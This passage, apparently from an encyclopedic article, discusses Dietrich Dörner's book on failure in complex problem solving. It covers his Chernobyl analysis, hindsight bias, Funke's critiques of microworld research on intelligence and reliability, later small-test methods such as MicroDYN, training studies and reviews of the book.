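INSAG-7 still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", but it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor attention to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, had been the senior person present that night and had served four years in prison for the accident. In *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991), he attributed it entirely to design faults. In a later article for NEI, he also rejected the idea that heavy coolant flow had made water boil at the bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but his view is no more one-sided than the one the Soviet delegation presented in Vienna.

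### Two stages of human failure

Salge places Dörner near the Soviet report on a scale that runs from blaming the design to blaming the staff, but considers him less one-sided because he asked why people in general find such systems hard to control. Salge argues that an analyst must separate the failures of the people who plan and design the reactor and the organisation around it from the failures of those who operate it. The operators might well have made the same mistakes in a different type of reactor without causing a disaster, because a reactor that shuts itself down when it loses water gives its crew more time and limits the effects of their errors. Stang (1996), in *Chernobyl*, similarly argues that the operators' errors depended on many other failures in the system.

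The distinction weakens Dörner's "entirely", but psychology still matters because it also affects designers' decisions. The engineers who learned about the rods in 1983 and assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise made the kind of mistake Dörner describes, failing to plan for things going wrong. But his account concentrates on the control room. He could have known about part of the problem, because Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the rod defect in 1987. The English edition, from which Salge takes the claim about psychological factors, appeared four years after INSAG-7.

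### Judging the crew afterwards

Anyone who reads about that night already knows how it ended, and Woods and Cook explain in *Perspectives on Human Error* how such knowledge can distort their judgement. In one study they cite, anaesthetists who read descriptions of identical care rated it as substandard when the patient had come to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. In other experiments, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had looked beforehand, even after the researchers warned them about the bias. Woods and Cook treat "human error" as the starting point for an investigation, and recommend asking what made sense to people at the time, given their knowledge, their goals and the competing demands on their attention.

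If the test had succeeded, a visitor might have admired the crew for saving a difficult night's work. The same decisions look reckless now partly because the reactor exploded. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, also doubt how far biases found among college students doing artificial tasks can explain a disaster, particularly when the researchers have not examined it in detail. Dörner can partly answer this, because he saw people overcorrect and neglect side effects in simulations before anyone knew the outcome. His experiments show that people have these habits, but not that the habits caused this accident.

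In their 2022 paper, Dörner and Güss acknowledge hindsight bias and give it as one reason for using simulations. Yet in the same section they call human error the "principal cause" of Chernobyl, relying on analyses from 1986 and 1990. They describe running the reactor at such low power as a safety violation, although the IAEA group had found thirty years earlier that no rule forbade it.

### The parts that hold up

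Dörner's account of the decision to continue holds up best. The IAEA group wrote that when the crew could not restore the planned power, they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot. The group considered these unapproved changes the most reprehensible thing the operators did, because the operators knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended. The hidden defect also does not excuse the position of the rods, since even well-designed rods would have been too far out to shut the reactor down quickly.

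The example of overcorrection is weaker. The investigators no longer blamed an operator for the collapse in power, though the crew did pull out far too many rods when trying to restore it. Switching on the extra pumps fits Dörner's point about side effects, but Hofinger and colleagues say only that a failure to consider side effects could explain it. They call their statements about the crew's thinking educated guesses and warn that it is easy, in such reconstructions, to assume that one event caused another because it came first.

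Dörner's argument about harmless violations is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The reactor had already run with too few rods for several hours on 25 April without incident. The IAEA group also thought that the operators took the disabling of safety systems rather lightly. But the written procedures were lax about this too, so some of what looks like rule-breaking was permitted. Hofinger and colleagues, citing Dörner, write that there seems to have been a longer history of violations, and Dörner and Güss write that there "probably" was. The argument is better documented for the reactor's designers. An accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type in 1975 and the discovery at Ignalina in 1983 had both pointed to dangerous faults, but the reactors kept running, and each year without a disaster made it easier to leave them as they were.

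## How psychologists, managers and general readers received the book

Much of the argument over Dörner's work predates the book. German readers learned of the experiments in 1981, when Dieter E. Zimmer wrote about "the great mayor game" in the weekly *Die Zeit*. *Der Spiegel* asked in a headline that year whether environmental and economic policy overtaxed the minds of voters and politicians. Funke, who cites both articles in his 1986 survey, connects the *Spiegel* headline with the claim that the Tanaland students lacked the mental tools for complex systems. Psychologists argued mostly about the research reports of the 1970s and the Lohhausen monograph of 1983, and later about microworlds in general. Reactions to the book itself came mainly from reviewers and from people who hoped to use it at work.

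### Intelligence and success

Dörner's group had expected more intelligent participants to be better mayors of Lohhausen. They gave the participants two standard tests, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices and Cattell's Culture Fair test, in which people mainly have to find the rule behind a set of figures. Neither score correlated noticeably with success, but the experimenters' impressions of the participants' intelligence did. Perhaps the experimenters saw something the tests missed, or perhaps participants seemed more intelligent because their towns were thriving.

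The group blamed the tests, because an intelligence test gives people all the information they need, whereas a mayor has to look for it. Funke thought this criticism was fair, but he said the group had not considered another explanation, that their measure of success might be poor. People who take an intelligence test twice get similar results, but Dörner's group did not discuss whether people who governed Lohhausen twice would too.

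An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A game's reliability is the correlation between the same people's results when they play it twice. In theory, no test can correlate with the game's results at more than the square root of its reliability.

Funke (1983), in *Einige Bemerkungen zu Problemen der Problemlöseforschung*, showed how much a participant's apparent success depends on the measure used. He used the Tailorshop, a microworld with 24 variables in which the participant runs a shirt-making workshop. Earlier researchers had counted the months in which the firm's cash rose, so a participant who bought a new machine every month would look like a failure even if the firm was growing. Funke instead counted the months in which the firm's total capital, including machines, vans and stock, rose.

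Forty-eight psychology students ran the simulated workshop for twelve months of simulated time. Half had scored in the top quarter of a larger group on Raven's intelligence test, and half in the bottom quarter. By the old count, intelligence made no significant difference. By Funke's count, the high scorers had 3.96 good months on average and the low scorers 2.25. Fourteen students played again two weeks later. Their two results correlated at 0.20 by the old count and at 0.80 by Funke's. With a reliability of 0.20, even a perfect intelligence test could not correlate with success by the old count at more than about 0.45.

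Fourteen people are very few, and intelligence accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in success. Funke also showed some figures that the original version hid, which made the task more like a test. Even the brighter students increased the firm's capital in only a third of the months, so his result is compatible with Dörner's observation that clever people often manage such systems badly.

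Another objection was that the participants were students of above-average intelligence. Differences in intelligence within such a group are small and cannot explain much.

Hidden information might also explain the result. In 1981, Putz-Osterloh and Lüer had 70 students run the Tailorshop and gave some of them a diagram of how the variables were linked. Among students with the diagram, the more intelligent did better, but intelligence made no clear difference among the rest. They concluded that intelligence tests measure an ability that works when the facts are laid out, and that this is seldom the case in real problems. Funke gave half of his participants the same diagram and could not confirm that it helped intelligent people more, but he calculated that he had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected.

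Stadler and colleagues settled part of this dispute in 2015 by combining results from 60 samples with more than 13,000 people (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017, *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*). The average correlation between intelligence and success was 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49 (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018, *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*). It was 0.34 for lifelike microworlds and 0.58 for very small artificial systems. So intelligence does help, but in lifelike microworlds it accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in people's success.

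Part of the gap between 0.34 and 0.58 probably comes from measurement. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that a single run of a lifelike microworld is like a test with one question. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, cite two studies that used statistical models to allow for measurement error and estimated the correlation between reasoning and success in the Tailorshop at 0.76 and 0.86. On those figures, intelligence would account for more than half of the differences in success.

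In 1990, 137 Berlin school students who had explored the Tailorshop a year earlier ran it twice. Of the components of intelligence the researchers measured, only reasoning predicted success, especially reasoning with numbers. Its influence was mainly indirect, and the students' knowledge of the system contributed independently. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is not enough evidence for a separate ability to solve complex problems, which Dörner's group had called "operative intelligence".

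The Lohhausen group offered self-confidence as an alternative to intelligence in explaining success. They also had a questionnaire about how people steer their own thinking, and its total score correlated with success at 0.57. Funke suspected that the scores correlated with success only when people filled in the questionnaire after playing, when they knew how they had done. He gave it to his Tailorshop participants both before and after. With his measure of success, the correlation was 0.18 before the game and 0.27 afterwards, neither statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect, but the result is a reason for caution about Dörner's theory of the sense of competence, because a correlation between confidence and success could arise from success making people confident.

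### Theory and standards

In his 1986 survey, Funke also complained that five years of work on Lohhausen had produced a theory that was mainly a list of mental operations, such as breaking a thing into its components or working out what depends on what. Dörner replied to this sort of criticism by attacking the usual method of experimental psychology. He argued that if everything in the mind interacts, isolating two or three variables in a laboratory reveals little about how it normally works. He wanted psychologists to spend more time describing behaviour exactly, like naturalists collecting beetles and butterflies. Funke saw little use in gathering huge amounts of data and hoping that a theory would follow, and he offered his own study as proof that controlled experiments were possible.

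The standards of success were also unclear. In Lohhausen, five experimenters and a group of laypeople independently rated how 17 key variables had developed. Their ratings agreed, which Dörner's group took as evidence that the standard was sound. Funke found the agreement suspicious, because experts ought to see things that laypeople do not. Perhaps both groups had only looked at whether the curves went up. Funke also tried to calculate the best possible first month for a simplified Tailorshop, but the program could not find an optimum. Without one, researchers can say that one participant did better than another on some measure, but not how far either fell short of the best possible result.

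People may look more capable on tasks for which researchers know the best solution. In 1979, Thalmaier had 20 mathematics students land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. The best method is to fall freely to a certain height and then brake fully. Over 20 attempts, the students learned to cope with the nonlinear changes in speed and height, and Thalmaier concluded that such changes do not overtax people from the outset. The participants who acted as rulers in Dörner's simulations had a much larger system, vaguer goals and only one attempt. Some of their trouble with time may therefore reflect a lack of practice and quick feedback rather than a fixed limit of the mind.

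A 1985 study of Moro by Strohschneider supports Dörner's preference for studying behaviour over results. When people played again, the measured state of the simulated country was not very stable from one game to the next, but measures of what participants did were more stable. A person's way of governing may therefore be a fairly lasting trait, even when the outcome depends partly on luck.

### The objections of 1978

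Dörner and Reither had foreseen some of the criticism. In their 1978 paper on Tanaland they listed four objections and answered them:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent a system that participants do not know, and then discover, trivially, that it is too hard for them | People are in the same position with political, economic and ecological problems |
| Real decision-makers know more about their field | They often decide without such knowledge, or acquire it only on the job |
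| Real decisions usually come from groups | True, but individuals bring their own habits into the group |
| Planning games are about results as well as the process | The researchers were mainly interested in how people reach decisions |

In 1986, Funke thought the first two objections were still reasonable, because those who answered them simply assumed that the simulations resemble reality. Researchers can at least test the second objection by having experienced people take part in a simulation.

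In 1981 Reither used Dagu, a simulated region for development aid, to compare twelve aid workers who had six to eight years' experience in Africa or Asia with twelve who had not yet started. The newcomers jumped more between topics and thought more in single chains of cause and effect, while the experienced workers thought more in networks. But they also acted blindly, taking measures regardless of the conditions in order to show continuity, and even they could not stabilise the population. The participants worked in threes, so there were only four groups on each side.

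*Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) reports a similar pattern from earlier American trials of the simulated chocolate company. Among 150 people, business owners finished with the most money, followed by business students and then psychology students, but profits fell in all three groups. Experience seems to help people run these systems, though not enough to make them good at it, which weakens the objection that Dörner's results apply only to ignorant students.

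### From simulated towns to small tests

By the 1980s, researchers had dozens of microworlds, each with its own program. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, explains that this made their results almost impossible to compare. If people did well in one town and badly in another, nobody could tell whether the experiment or the program was responsible. He proposed building all the tasks from the same kind of equations, for example:

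*Y*(*t* + 1) = 2*A*(*t*)

*Z*(*t* + 1) = 3*A*(*t*) − 2*B*(*t*) + 0.5*Y*(*t*) + 0.9*Z*(*t*)

The participant sets *A* and *B* and watches *Y* and *Z*, without seeing the equations. If everything starts at zero, setting only *A* to 10 moves *Y* to 20 and *Z* to 30 in the next step. Starting again and setting only *B* to 10 moves *Z* to −20 and leaves *Y* at zero. After a few more trials, a careful participant can draw the whole system. The researcher knows what there was to discover and can make the task harder by adding a link.

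Such tasks take minutes, so one person can do many of them, which makes the total score reliable. In a series called MicroDYN, people explore each system for a few minutes, draw its structure, and then control it for four steps. PISA 2012, the international comparison of school students, included tasks of this kind, and a company sells a version to employers.

Funke had helped develop this approach but came to think that others had taken it too far. In 2015, Greiff and colleagues reported that the small tests were more valid than classical microworlds. Funke and colleagues objected that the comparison was between 28 small tasks and a single run of the Tailorshop. When reasoning ability was controlled for, MicroDYN and the Tailorshop correlated almost equally with science grades (0.13 and 0.12). In two other studies, Tailorshop results correlated with ratings of job performance at 0.22 and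 0.29, with intelligence controlled for. These correlations are small, but they are some of the better evidence that a microworld can measure something relevant to real work.

They also argued that nearly all MicroDYN tasks can be solved with one strategy, changing one thing at a time. In one study, use of this strategy correlated at 0.97 with understanding of the systems, so the test measured little besides use of the strategy. A mayor cannot use it in the same way, because the town keeps changing while he waits to see the effect of his one change.

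In 2017, after more than 40 years of dispute, Dörner and Funke published their first joint paper. "We have found common ground!" they wrote in a closing note. They accepted that small systems suit some kinds of testing, but argued more broadly that simple linear tasks do not produce the behaviour that had made the field interesting. A simulated ticket machine, for example, does not provoke an emergency reaction. Simple tasks also do not bring out the planning failures or cultural differences that researchers had found in larger microworlds. In one comparison, Germans asked more than Brazilians did about the background of a problem and were less optimistic about solving it.

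This reply is convincing about the purpose of the research, because someone who wants to study how people neglect side effects needs a system that has them. But it does not remove the difficulty that led Funke to use small systems. Süß and Kretzschmar, who also want researchers to return to lifelike microworlds, recommend measuring each person's performance more than once.

### Advice and training

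The book's advice to managers is modest. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Dörner says the only thing that matters is developing common sense, and that people don't need "exotic mental capabilities". He also wants them to learn to think about how things develop over time and how the parts of a system connect. In the last chapter he briefly suggests practising with computer simulations.

Susan Stepney, a computer scientist who reviewed the book on her website in 2002, describes one of its experiments, in which people trained in "strategic thinking" did no better than an untrained group. Dörner concludes from this that training is not enough and that people need experience.

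Donovan and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with only ten minutes of training, which they gave to 38 of 69 graduate business students. Eight slides explained the steps of decision-making, from setting goals to checking effects. These students also received a handout with three questions to ask themselves while playing: what they had done well, what they could do better, and how they could use the steps more effectively. All 69 students then ran the chocolate company for at least eight simulated months.

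All groups lost money, but the trained students lost less. All started with $2.18 million, and over the eight months the trained students' balance averaged $1.66 million, against $1.22 million for the others. The difference was almost one standard deviation, which is large for ten minutes of training. The trained students changed their decisions on advertising and sales representatives more often, and dealt better with an early shortage of nut chocolate. They did not respond more often than the others when their balance fell sharply at the start.

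This result calls for caution because the researchers trained one evening class and not another, instead of assigning students to the two groups at random. The untrained class did nothing in place of the training, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. Everyone played immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the students would remember any of the training a month later or use it in a real firm.

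In an earlier experiment with the fire-fighting game, Güss and colleagues had some participants use a break to answer three questions about what they did and did not understand, and what they would do differently. These participants did better than others who spent the break on an unrelated task. This fits the Lohhausen finding that successful mayors reflected more on how they were working. However, Dörner and Funke cite a training experiment in which participants learned more about a system but did not control it better. The evidence as a whole suggests that prompts to reflect can help people with the task in front of them, but it gives less reason to think that a course can make someone better at managing complex systems in general.

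Other fields have also taken up the book's ideas. In *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, Kovalenko and Sornette (2012) propose "crisis flight simulators", in which decision-makers would live through possible crises as pilots do in training. They offer these as a remedy for the "logic of failure" and for the illusion of control, people's belief that they control more than they do. They assume that people make progress only by experiencing such scenarios, which is close to Dörner's conclusion.

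In system dynamics, which uses computer models to study feedback and delay, Strohhecker borrowed Dörner's phrase for the title of his paper on stockrooms. He lists Lohhausen and the cold store alongside experiments by other researchers. In one, the "beer game", teams managed stocks of beer, and their average costs were ten times the benchmark. In another, a naive rule for managing a new product did better than the participants in 87 per cent of cases. Unlike Lohhausen, these studies compared people with a fixed benchmark, and they suggest that poor control also occurs outside Dörner's programs.

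### Reviews of the book

When the English edition appeared in 1996, Kirkus Reviews called it "challenging, though preliminary" and praised the simulations as elegant and revealing. The reviewer expected managers looking for the latest technique to seize on the book, but thought it more useful as a guide to future research than as a manual.

Some advisers to managers recommended the book. In *A favorite book* (2008), an analyst at the technology research firm Forrester suggested it to anyone running a company, a large team, an acquisition or a data centre. The analyst wrote that Dörner's students "invariably" killed off the whole population of a simulated African village, which makes the results sound more uniform than they were. The reviewer for the maintenance consultancy Assetivity was keen to read the book because James Reason, a British psychologist known for his work on human error,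 had praised it highly. Hachette Book Group advertises it to managers and policymakers as "a compass for intelligent planning" and describes the simulations as "often hilarious".

Stepney was less satisfied. She called it "the first half of a potentially excellent book" and gave it a rating that meant it passed the time. She accepted the account of how people fail, which seemed to her to come from detailed experiments. But Dörner then sets out a general model of problem-solving and says people should use it, and she found no experiment comparing people who followed the model with people who did not. Readers therefore cannot know whether it works better than the habits he criticises.

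She was also surprised that Dörner said so little about simulating one's own problem to test plans before acting. She wondered whether people who had grown up playing *Sim City*, the computer game in which players run a town, would do any better in his experiments.
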